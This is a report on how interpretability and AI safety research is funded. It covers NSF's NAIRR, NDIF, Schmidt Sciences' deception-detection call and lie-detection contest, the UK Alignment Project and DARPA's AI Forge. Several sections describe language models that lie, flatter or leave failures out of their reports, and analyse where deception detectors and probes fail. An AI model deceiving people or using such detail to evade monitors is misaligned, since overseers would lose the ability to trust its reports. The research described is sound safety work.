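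Much of NSF's newest money goes to organising computing rather than buying it. A $35 million award over five years pays the San Diego Supercomputer Center to coordinate NAIRR, run its website and support users. NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. It will fund their coordination, training and teaching materials, while universities, states, charities and companies pool resources for the computers. CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer* reports that Nexus, which NSF supported with $20 million, will reserve at least 90% of its capacity for researchers across the country. AI Forge also includes credits for models and computing. NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, although senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it one.

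### Does free access steer research?

Like the shared software in the earlier worked example, NDIF makes it easier for many groups at once to switch to interpretability research, because its engineers run large models for them. A group new to the field still has to learn the methods, but it does not have to buy a server first.

Free access may also affect which models people study. In late 2024, NDIF offered researchers free use of Llama 3.1 405B if they would help test the system. Those who accepted had a reason to design experiments around that model, even if another would have suited their question better. Availability also influenced Wang and colleagues' choice of Pythia and OLMo.

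These examples make the steering effect plausible but do not measure it. The survey of 184 papers shows which models researchers used but not why they chose them. An evaluator could count the papers on a model before and after NDIF began hosting it, then compare the change with the change for a similar model that NDIF did not host.

If many groups study the same model, such as Llama 3.1, they can check each other's findings and build on them. But they might also mistake a peculiarity of that model for a general fact about language models. NDIF can reduce that risk by hosting models of similar size from different developers, so that researchers can repeat an experiment on another model with little extra work. However, each additional model takes up processors that could serve users of the others.

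### Credit for building tools

A common worry is that universities reward papers more than software maintenance, so a young researcher who spends a year on a shared tool may damage her career. NDIF's developers have received some conventional credit through a 20-author paper describing the system, which appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They ask users to cite it.

They get credit from that paper for building the system, but not for keeping it working. Adding a new model or fixing a fault that has held up fifty laboratories may produce nothing to publish. One well-funded and widely cited project is also weak evidence of how tool builders fare in general. Finding that out would require comparing their later jobs and promotions with those of similar researchers who mainly used such tools. A funder that shares the worry can pay for professional engineers, whose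 careers do not depend on publications.

### What remains closed

NDIF cannot host models such as GPT or Claude, because their owners do not release the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same design, keeping the weights on their own machines, accepting experiments as intervention graphs and returning only the results. Garçon shows that at least one company has built comparable access for its own staff.

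However, companies may refuse because they want to protect their trade secrets and the security of their models. NDIF's developers acknowledge that access to a model's internals can help people exploit its weaknesses. A company could limit which activations outsiders may save, or admit only approved teams, but each restriction would rule out some experiments.

Until companies open their models in this way, academics have to infer what happens inside them from open-weight models, which may differ from the strongest closed ones in size, design and training. Suppose a group finds a set of activations in Llama 3.1 405B that makes the model agree with a user's mistaken belief. The group could repeat the experiment on open-weight models from other developers, then use NAIRR's access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's services to test whether a closed model also agrees with mistaken beliefs under the same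 kinds of pressure. If it does, the finding becomes more relevant to that model, but a different mechanism could still be causing the behaviour.

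## Charitable and pooled funds: Schmidt Sciences and the UK Alignment Project

Eric Schmidt, OpenAI's partner in the Fast Grants, also supports AI research through Schmidt Sciences, a charity he set up with his wife Wendy. In spring 2026 it invited proposals for a pilot programme on interpretability. The programme aimed to detect when language models deceive people and to stop the deception, a narrower goal than OpenAI's. Schmidt Sciences also required new tools to beat methods that do not use a model's weights. A contest it helped to run that summer showed that this is hard to do.

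### The 2026 interpretability call

Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. A group could ask for the full $1 million even for a one-year project. Universities, national laboratories and non-profit institutes in any country could apply.

The call had three main directions. The first was detecting contradictions between a model's outputs and what it internally represents as true. The second was steering, which meant changing a model's activations or weights to make it more truthful without unintended side effects. The third was applying detection and steering, for example by showing users how truthful each answer seems to be.

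Deception in this sense includes flattery, misplaced confidence and leaving out something the user needs to know, as well as lies. But Schmidt Sciences excluded interpretability research that does not test its effect on deception. A new kind of sparse autoencoder would qualify only if the researchers measured whether it improved detection or steering. A study of how to explain loan refusals to would-be borrowers would probably not qualify.

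UC Santa Cruz sent the notice *Open call* (2026) to its science researchers on 23 March, nine weeks before the deadline. A laboratory new to interpretability could hardly have run convincing pilot experiments in that time, so the call probably suited groups already working on the subject.

The charity capped indirect costs at 10%, as OpenAI had for its Fast Grants. If the cap works in the same way, a $1 million award would include about $91,000 in indirect costs. At the 50% federal rate in the earlier example, the university would receive about $455,000 in indirect costs for the same research. A low rate gets the charity more research for its money, but the university has to cover the difference.

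Applicants could ask for time on Schmidt Sciences' own computers instead of money for computing. They could also get credits for commercial models and help from professional software engineers.

Schmidt Sciences promised decisions by summer 2026. On 23 November, the news list on its home page included 28 fellows in another AI programme and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, but no interpretability awards. The charity may have chosen projects without announcing them.

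Schmidt Sciences also has a larger programme, the Science of Trustworthy AI, for research on predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced models. In 2026 it offered up to $1 million in the lower tier and $1 million to $5 million in the upper tier, again for one to three years. Some of the programme's awards are close to interpretability. Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* describes Syrgkanis's project with Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon to make models' step-by-step accounts of their reasoning match how they reach their answers. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when and why language models engage in motivated reasoning, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

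### Beating methods that ignore the weights

Researchers can test whether access to a model's weights helps detect its lies by comparing a detector trained on the model's activations with a method that reads only the text. Even if the detector catches most of the lies, they may be obvious to anyone who reads the conversation. If so, access to the weights has added nothing, and a regulator or customer could do the same job without it.

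By 2026 funders had good reason to insist on such comparisons. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford published in early 2025, compared ways of steering models towards a chosen concept and of detecting the concept in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that changed their activations. Sparse autoencoders were worse at detection than both simpler methods that read activations and methods that read only the text. A baseline that doesn't use the model's weights would therefore have revealed both weaknesses.

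Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, give a clear example of the problem from a detector of their own. They had language models play honest and deceptive characters and recorded the activations. They then calculated

d = (average activations of the deceptive characters) − (average activations of the honest characters).

The further a new reply's activations point in the direction d, the more likely the detector is to classify the reply as a lie. The researchers measured its success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

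One of their tests came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open-weight models. Llama 3.3 70B had answered questions about hazardous subjects and sometimes falsely denied knowing the answer. The detector scored 0.912, but a rule that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge scored 0.916, because 125 of the 139 lies were such denials and most of the honest replies were not.

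Al Zami and colleagues then compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The detector's score fell to 0.721, within the range of scores from randomly chosen directions. Another detector, which compared activations for questions the model could answer with those for questions nobody can answer, scored 0.793. It beat the random directions on this model and on two of three others, though only narrowly on one of those two. A model's activations may therefore contain some information about its lies that is not in its words, but the original score of 0.912 was not evidence of this.

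Requiring a baseline may discourage some groups from applying, because a method that will eventually be useful may lose to a simple rule at first. Schmidt Sciences reduced this problem for steering by welcoming negative results that show where ordinary retraining consistently beats interpretability-based methods, but it made no similar offer for detection.

### A contest to catch lies

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* announced a contest between "red teams", which would produce deceptive behaviour, and "blue teams", which would try to detect it. The charity ran the contest in summer 2026 with NDIF and Cadenza Labs, a research group that works on lie detection. The organisers wanted to know which methods work best and how much it helps to have access to a model's internals.

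Each red team built a dataset of conversations in which language models sometimes lied. According to Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, an accepted team received $10,000 and up to $2,000 in computing, then another $15,000 if its dataset met an agreed specification. It had to keep the data secret until the contest ended. Cadenza Labs, NDIF and Schmidt Sciences' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) reports that there were nine red teams, so together they could have received $243,000, including computing, almost five times the $50,000 in prizes for the blue teams.

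The blue teams had four weeks to write software that scored each statement. The organisers ranked the teams by their software's average AUROC on datasets the teams had never seen. NDIF ran the models. In the black-box track, the software could read the conversation, query the suspect model and use a smaller model that the organisers trusted. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect model's internals.

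EleutherAI, a non-profit that had also received a Fast Grant, submitted a black-box entry (EleutherAI, 2026). Its software hid the suspect's reply and had the small model answer the question itself. The small model then rewrote the suspect's reply as a list of plain claims and classified the reply as honest or deceptive. It classified each reply twice, swapping the order of the two options, to cancel out any bias toward the first.

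The table shows scores on two practice datasets that the organisers used for a public ranking during the contest. SAIN is a team from Groningen.

| Method | Uses internals? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best probe | Yes | 0.644 |
| Organisers' language-model judge | No | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI's black-box entry | No | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's white-box entry | Yes | 0.945 |
| SAIN's black-box entry | No | About 0.95 |
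| SAIN's white-box entry | Yes | About 0.97 |

Access to model internals raised the two leading teams' scores by only about 0.02. EleutherAI suspects that most of the strong white-box entries, like its own, were black-box methods with a little extra information. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winning white-box entry relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its conversation on the hidden datasets. This method requires access to the model but little understanding of how it works.

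When Schmidt Sciences invited proposals, it described probes as the best current method of detecting deception. The contest makes this look doubtful, but Al Zami and colleagues calculate that a standard probe would still have come fifth among 30 published entries on the eight hidden datasets they could test. Their own combination of two detectors would have come 16th.

The practice data also favoured black-box methods, because many of the lies were false statements about well-known facts, which a judge can identify without access to the model's activations. Judges have an advantage even when the reply contains no facts. EleutherAI's researchers chose 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same denial of knowledge. Three judges still separated the lies from the honest denials, with AUROCs of 0.66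 to 0.76. Checking whether a small model could answer the question worked even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82, because language models are trained on much of the same text and tend to answer the same questions correctly. When the denials concerned the suspect model itself, with no outside facts to check, the judges did no better than chance.

Examining a model's internals should therefore help most when the model lies about something only it knows, but the evidence so far is mixed. Al Zami and colleagues tested models trained to hide that they knew the user's gender. Their knowledge detector scored 0.861 on a version of Llama, slightly above the 0.824 that random directions could reach. On a version of Mistral it scored 0.440, which is worse than guessing.

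*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that reading a model's activations has a larger advantage over reading its output probabilities when the model lies confidently. As Gemma 2 9B became more confident in its false answers, the score of a detector that used only output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the score of one that read activations stayed near 0.95. The test used one model, which lied because its prompt told it to, so other researchers need to repeat it before a funder relies on the result.

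### What blinding adds

A researcher who knows which lies a detector will be tested on can keep adjusting it until it catches them. On Llama, probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset but only 0.732 on others. EleutherAI tested five probes on a wide range of data, and each ranked honest replies as more likely to be lies than actual lies in at least one new setting. A team that chooses its own test can publish the higher score in good faith, whereas testing on hidden datasets measures how well its detector works on data it wasn't tuned for.

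The contest was only partly blind, however. Entrants did not know what the hidden lies looked like, but they knew they were looking for lies and how the organisers defined a lie. They could also try their software on the practice data every 30 minutes. Schmidt Sciences had hoped the contest would show whether tools can reveal deceptive behaviours "not known about in advance". In a stricter test, teams would have to work out whether anything was wrong with a model without knowing what kind of fault to expect.

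Hidden datasets also become less useful as tests after a contest, because researchers can then tune their methods to them. Al Zami and colleagues guarded against this by setting their procedure before they looked at the test data, and they report departing from it twice. This is good practice, but readers have to trust the researchers more than they would if someone else ran the test.

Blinding does not help if the labels are wrong. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, in which case it is mistaken but not lying. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that models trained to lie often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so earlier results on such models, good or bad, are hard to interpret. The researchers built 13 models whose beliefs they could check in the models' written reasoning.

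Even that solution leaves out lies that no known method can detect, which are the ones a funder should worry about most. The red team has to prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and it can't do that without some way of detecting the lie.

### A pilot that may lead to more money

Schmidt Sciences says that signs of meaningful progress in the pilot "may unlock a significantly larger investment in this space". It does not say how much it might invest or what would count as progress.

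Staging a whole programme in this way creates different incentives from staging a single project. In the Trustworthy AI programme, payments after the first year depend on progress towards the goals in the team's proposal, according to Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026). A group that drops a failing method has to convince the charity that it is still on course, which favours low-risk methods, as Manso's theory predicts. In the interpretability pilot, grantees submit reports and meet programme officers, but Schmidt Sciences says the meetings are not evaluative. A group can therefore be fairly open about a failure.

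The pilot's grantees share an interest in the field's reputation, because if most of them report progress, all of them may be able to apply for more money. Any one group has little incentive to exaggerate, since one disappointing project would hardly change the decision about further funding, but Schmidt Sciences would still be judging the field from reports by people who stand to gain. Scores on hidden datasets would be better evidence. If white-box entries moved well ahead of black-box ones in a second contest, Schmidt Sciences would have a reason to invest that did not depend on its grantees' reports. It has not said that it will use the contest this way.

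### The UK Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that studies risks from advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project. The project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million in funding. By its first awards in early 2026, the total had reached £27 million, or about $36 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The contributors include public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total.

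The project's research agenda has a section on interpretability, alongside sections on subjects such as complexity theory and economics. AISI does not say how many of the awards went to interpretability. It describes the winners as working in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

At the launch, the government offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services. If the 60 winning projects shared the whole £27 million, they would receive an average of £450,000 each. The actual average is probably lower, because AISI was already planning another round.

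University researchers lead two of the three projects that UK AISI highlights. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

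As AISI describes them, neither project is about the internals of a trained model. The third, at the non-profit LawZero, is closer to explainable AI. One part of its system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

The project attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited full proposals from 101 of the applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets. It funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of the original applicants but 59% of those who wrote a full proposal. By Gross and Bergstrom's reasoning, this should waste less effort than asking everyone for a full proposal, because most unsuccessful applicants are rejected before they have spent much time.

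Coefficient Giving, a US charity known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, also asked for a short initial application, of only 300 words, in its 2025 call on technical AI safety. The charity's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It planned to spend $40 million on the call, or substantially more if the applications were good enough, so this one call was worth more than the whole Alignment Project. The call covered 21 research areas, some of them in interpretability, such as monitoring a model through its activations, and gave applicants a much wider choice of topic than Schmidt Sciences' pilot did. The charity marked the areas it was most eager to fund and those where it would apply a high standard.

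### When a few funders share a view

These sources of money overlap. Schmidt Sciences pays for its own two programmes, funded the contest and contributes to the Alignment Project. It also helped to pay for the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, as did Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which also support the Alignment Project. A researcher rejected by one fund may find that the next has the same donors, although each fund makes its own selection.

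The funders also have similar concerns, chiefly that advanced AI systems will deceive people or escape their control. If they are wrong about which questions matter or how to define terms, much of a small field may repeat their mistake. The contest, for example, took its definition of a lie from Liars' Bench, under which a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. EleutherAI objects that this covers a reply in which the model announces that it will give a deceptive answer and then gives one, which misleads nobody. The definition also misses an AI agent that leaves a failure out of its report without stating anything false. Schmidt Sciences counts such omissions as deception in its call for proposals, but teams trying to win the contest had no reason to build a detector for them.

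Defenders of charitable funding reply that charities pay for work that ordinary peer review passes over. This is plausible for a young subject with few established experts to support it on review panels. But Schmidt Sciences and AISI both use outside reviewers, so they differ from ordinary peer review mainly in what they ask reviewers to look for. Schmidt Sciences' first criterion is whether a proposal fits its own agenda. AISI's university examples also do little to support the defenders' argument, since professors of that standing at Yale, MIT and Stanford can usually raise money elsewhere.

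A better test would be to follow the 41 applicants whom AISI shortlisted but did not fund. If most of them soon won ordinary research grants for the same work, the Alignment Project was mostly paying for research that other funders would have supported. If most dropped the work, the project's defenders would have a good case, but the concentration of funding would also be more worrying, because a handful of like-minded donors would be deciding whether such work happens at all.

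## AI Forge, the US government programme of 2026

AI Forge, which the US government launched in June 2026, pays American universities for one-year projects on interpretability and related subjects. Unlike the charitable funds, it serves sponsors who want to use AI in military and intelligence work and need to know when they can rely on it. DARPA and NSF developed the programme with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models.

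### From one line in a plan to 15 challenges

The programme began as an item in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan noted that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended a technology programme, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, AI control (techniques for making a system do what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). The plan set no budget for it.

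DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to turn these subjects into research questions. *AI Forge*, DARPA's report that June, includes eight unnamed leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies among the participants. It lists no universities, although universities were to lead all the research. CHIST-ERA, by contrast, had based its call on a workshop of researchers.

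The June report sets out 15 challenges, five for each subject. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This argument is plausible for a system that must run on a classified network, but less so for most of the interpretability challenges. A company that sells AI agents to banks, for example, also needs to find out why an agent went wrong. DARPA hopes that early results will persuade companies to invest in the same research, so it must expect at least some of the work to become profitable. Companies might then do the same research without public money, but a year or two later.

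### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA uses "interpretability" to cover both explanations for users and studies of a network's internals, and wants to turn both into tools that people can use during operations.

For the first challenge, DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms caused a decision and how they will behave under stress. Many existing methods show only that some feature was associated with the decision. An AI Forge team could start by setting the activations for district wealth to zero in the bank's loan network. It would also have to use its findings to predict how the network will treat unusual applications, and then check those predictions.

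The second challenge is to trace a failure back through a long series of steps without access to model internals. Suppose an AI agent that orders spare parts for an airbase orders ten times too many because it misread a message 4,000 steps earlier. Investigators could correct the message and rerun the sequence to see whether the agent still orders too many, but they would first have to find the message. Changing each step in turn and running the sequence ten times per change, to allow for chance, would take 40,000 runs. DARPA wants tools that monitor agents continuously and keep records that investigators can verify, which would narrow the search.

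The third challenge is to automate explanation, because experts cannot analyse every model by hand. If one AI system explains another, its explanations may be fluent but wrong. DARPA therefore wants a system that continuously checks its explanations against the model's behaviour and adapts them to different users.

The fourth, like the second, is about agents, but it covers how they work as well as how they fail. An agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates a memory, so explaining one output of the underlying model may do little to explain why the agent took a series of actions. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common faults, or tracing odd behaviour to a particular part of training.

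The fifth challenge is to find ways to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, even when the systems have more knowledge than human experts. This counts only loosely as interpretability research, because people can sometimes establish that a system's answer is right without understanding how the system reached it. If an AI system proposes a new alloy, a laboratory can make the alloy and measure its strength. If the system writes a mathematical proof, software can check every line.

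DARPA's description of the challenge includes some interpretability. The agency wants researchers to assess explanations and causal accounts as well as code and experiments, and to produce a traceable record of the evidence for each result. When a result will take years to confirm, knowing how the system reached it could help a scientist decide whether to trust it. But most of the challenge is about expert judgement, automated judges and ways to test those judges. A chemist could do excellent work on it without studying how any AI system works, so counting all five challenges as interpretability research would overstate how much of that research AI Forge supports.

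Only the first challenge clearly requires access to a model's internals, and the second rules out such access. This makes the agenda more practical for universities, since a team can study a closed model's behaviour by paying to use it. It also means that a university could win an "interpretability" award for work that mechanistic interpretability researchers would not consider interpretability.

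### From membership to an award

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information dated 1 June, gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do. Each university had to send a single response approved by a senior official such as the vice-president for research. In *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026), the University of Colorado Boulder asked its researchers to reply by 16 June, which left six days to combine their answers. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

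The responses helped to create a forum of universities, companies and government bodies. Riverside Research, a non-profit that does defence research, manages the competition, and the software company GovSignals runs the website. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the process after a university joins has five main steps:

1. Riverside Research sends the call to members, and each university may answer with one five-page abstract.
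2. A governing council reads the abstracts and chooses some of the teams for a Pitch Day.
3. Those teams present their projects in person or online, and the council picks the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

The five-page limit should reduce the effort wasted on a failed application, although applicants must also supply staff CVs, a letter of endorsement, a resource estimate and an intellectual property statement. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and two intelligence entries, but does not say who sits on the council. If officials from these bodies dominate it, they will be good judges of what an operator needs but may be less able to tell whether a causal claim about a neural network is sound.

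The companies' part in selection is also unclear. In June, DARPA told universities that it might share their responses with company representatives who joined the forum, and warned them not to include confidential information. A company that helped write the challenges could therefore see which laboratories were best placed to solve them. It might then collaborate usefully with those laboratories or recruit their best students.

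### What the money can buy

In June DARPA announced projects of $750,000 to "$3M or higher", lasting up to a year. By the time universities applied, projects in the first cycle were capped at $1.5 million, including overheads. Computing was funded in addition to this, and GovSignals reports no fixed limit on it, so teams could request as much as they could justify.

With indirect costs at 50%, a $1.5 million award leaves $1 million for research. If each student or postdoctoral researcher costs $100,000 a year, this would pay for nine of them, a fifth of the professor's time and some travel. Few professors have nine people free to start a new project, and a student recruited for it would need about four more years of support when the money ran out. The easiest way to staff the project is to move people from other work, or to have several laboratories each contribute two or three people.

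The terms therefore favour large groups that already work on a closely related problem. These groups can produce results in a year, but they are also the most likely to have done similar research without the grant. A laboratory new to interpretability would spend much of its 12 months learning the methods. The general risks of short grants also apply, and GovSignals describes no renewal for projects that go well.

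The Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) offers longer grants than AI Forge, to teams in all the sciences that matter to defence. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* puts the average award for 2026 at $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year, the same annual rate as AI Forge's cap. Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, describes one award for more transparent AI, held by a team led from Rutgers that will combine machine learning with explicit logical rules. That team can recruit doctoral students with a reasonable hope of paying them until they finish, although its funding too depends on progress and on Congress.

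Because computing is outside the budget, a team does not have to choose between processor time and salaries, but it also has a reason to request more computing than it needs. The first cycle offered cloud computing and credits for models, but teams could not expect support for their own machines.

Credits do not necessarily give access to model internals. DARPA promises universities "frontier-scale compute and models", but its published terms do not require any company to let a team read or change a model's activations. Eight companies helped write the challenges, which put DARPA in an unusually good position to negotiate for such access, but it has not announced any.

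### Who may lead a project

Only US citizens and permanent residents may be principal investigators or co-investigators. A researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual work visa for foreign academics, may still be a project's technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch.

People on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, and new professors often spend their first years on an H-1B. The rule therefore most affects early-career researchers, who have the least to lose by moving into a new field. A visa holder who had the idea and wrote the abstract would have to find an eligible colleague to put in charge, and that colleague would get the formal credit, which matters for tenure.

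The Pentagon's general reason for such rules is to protect the research it funds from foreign influence and theft of intellectual property. It tightened that protection in January 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) But AI Forge pays for unclassified fundamental research whose results are meant to be shared openly, so excluding foreign project leaders cannot keep the results from foreign governments. It might protect discussions with military users or access to companies' systems, but rules for those discussions and systems could do the same with less harm to the research.

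The principal investigator must also spend at least 20% of her working time on the project for the whole year. This sensibly discourages famous professors from lending their names to a bid and leaving the work to others. Someone who already has four large grants may be unable to lead a project. The budget can pay a university to release a professor from courses, since the rule would otherwise exclude many people at teaching colleges. Co-investigators have no minimum, so a well-known professor with little time can still appear on several abstracts.

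National laboratories and the research centres that some universities run mainly for the Defense Department cannot take part, although the centres employ many of the engineers with experience of military systems. Companies and consultants can join a university's team if Riverside Research approves. A non-profit such as EleutherAI could presumably join too, but could not lead the team.

### One abstract per university

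A university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it sends two, the forum considers only the first valid one it receives. Carnegie Mellon, which has many AI laboratories, is limited to one entry, just like the University of Central Arkansas. This should spread applications widely and keep a few famous departments from filling the shortlist.

The drawback is that universities do part of the selection themselves, and the council never sees the ideas they reject. At a large university, a group working on network internals has to compete first against colleagues in AI control and computer security, and possibly against chemists who like the challenge on scientific discovery. University administrators will judge these proposals and may choose the professor with the best record of raising money. Interpretability could lose many good proposals at the universities that have the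 most to offer.

Researchers can partly avoid the limit by joining another university's abstract as co-investigators, which does not count against their own institution. A second group at Berkeley, for example, might join an abstract led by a university with fewer competing groups. This could create new collaborations, or it could add a nominal partner included mainly for its unused place in the competition.

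DARPA also asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days, whether they could handle classified work and what partnerships they had with defence companies. These questions favour institutions with experienced contract offices. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, a university can join the forum without an existing federal contract, but taking four months to settle the legal terms would seriously harm a one-year project.

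### Free results

Teams should release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0. Such licences let anyone use, change and sell the software, including companies that contributed nothing. This suits academics who want other laboratories to adopt their tools, but discourages professors who hope to found a company on a patent. Teams must also declare any older intellectual property the project depends on, so that nobody discovers later that a free tool needs a paid one.

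AI companies gain the most, since they have the staff to turn a research tool into a product. DARPA tells them they can "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". The programme therefore subsidises them, which is defensible if it makes their systems safer. Regulators and hospitals could use the same tools. The arrangement would look worse if companies received the tools but universities got no better access to the companies' models.

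Unlike those of DARPA's 2016 programme, AI Forge's published terms do not require experiments with people. DARPA wants "mission-relevant benchmarks" instead. A benchmark can show that a tool locates a fault, but not that a tired operator will understand the tool's report and act on it. A team that wanted to test this would have to fit the ethics reviews and the experiment into its 12 months.

### A shorter second agenda

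DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months because AI research moves quickly. Its second list, which appears in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges under four headings.

| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| AI control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| AI assurance | None | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

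The two remaining interpretability challenges are "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". DARPA wants to detect failures early enough to act, find out what caused them and correct them. Automated explanation and the workings of agents no longer have their own challenges, though either could form part of the new ones. The aim has narrowed from understanding a system in general to preventing and investigating its failures.

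DARPA moved the evaluation of AI in science to the new heading of AI assurance, which supports the view that it was never really interpretability. Without it, interpretability's share of the challenges fell only slightly, from four of the original 15 (27%) to two of the current nine (22%). The number of challenges does not indicate how DARPA will divide the money.

Revising the list often keeps the programme from spending years on a method that has stopped working, but it is harder on researchers. A university that loses in one cycle may revise its idea and try again only if the idea fits the new list. For example, a laboratory that spent the summer of 2026 on pilot experiments for automated explanation, and whose abstract failed, would now have to present the work as predicting failures or establishing causes. Some laboratories will change their research to fit the new list, while others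 will only describe it differently.

The first cycle had produced no results that could have caused the revision. The first competition had closed, but in October 2026 the forum's website showed no awards, and GovSignals counted 129 member institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The council may have chosen winners whose subcontracts were still being negotiated. AI Forge had by then produced two research agendas, but no research that outsiders could assess. GovSignals said it would publish the next schedule on 23 October.

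### What outsiders had asked for

Several groups had called for federal support before the programme existed. In a 2025 memo, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, asked the government to invest in interpretability research, make research agreements with AI companies and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes uses. CNAS had also asked for federal funding of interpretability.

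AI Forge meets the first of the federation's requests on a small scale, and brings companies into the discussion without requiring them to provide anything specific. It does not change what the government buys, which may matter more than the size of the grants. A rule that the military pay more for systems its operators can inspect would give every supplier a commercial reason to work on interpretability, which would weaken DARPA's argument that the market neglects the subject. But the government would need a test of whether a system is interpretable, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some of AI Forge's projects could help develop one.

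Some AI safety researchers welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post that reproduces a letter from DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, calls the project a crucial step towards getting safety research into government and military systems. Others in the field may disagree, since a tool that makes commanders trust an autonomous weapon could lead them to use it more. DARPA's stated hypothesis is that the research will speed up the adoption of AI. A team that found a system too unpredictable to deploy would have done valuable work, but it is not yet known whether the council would count that as a success.

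### Does AI Forge add to ordinary grants?

In 2025, NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants, many of them in education or on widening participation in science, and made fewer new awards than usual. The White House then asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by 57%, to $3.9 billion, while keeping its AI spending roughly level at about $655 million. In January 2026, Congress instead gave NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before.

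AI research was therefore safer than most other subjects, even in the White House's proposal. But "AI" in these budgets includes using AI to discover drugs or design materials, and the new money has gone to such uses. The Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science, is much larger than AI Forge. The White House announced more than $5 billion for it in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. AI Forge is a $40 million initiative, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission*.

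| Programme | Announced money | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | AI for science, across several agencies |
| NSF's programmable laboratories | $400 million over four years | 20 laboratories |
| MURI awards for 2026 | $150 million over five years | 20 university teams in many sciences |
| Open models for science | $75 million from NSF, $77 million from Nvidia | Fully open AI models |
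| AI Forge | $40 million | One-year projects on interpretability, control and security |

The fourth programme may help interpretability research as much as the last, although that is not its purpose. NSF and the chip maker Nvidia are funding the development of a set of open models, led by the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes OLMo. Academics of any nationality can study the internals of such models without winning a competition.

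A 2026 NSF letter also encourages researchers applying to its existing programmes to align their proposals with the Genesis Mission's goal of faster scientific discovery. This is optional, but an applicant who wants to study why a language model flatters its users may wonder whether reviewers will now prefer work on models for studying proteins. She could describe her project as helping to make AI systems that do science trustworthy, and that might be accurate.

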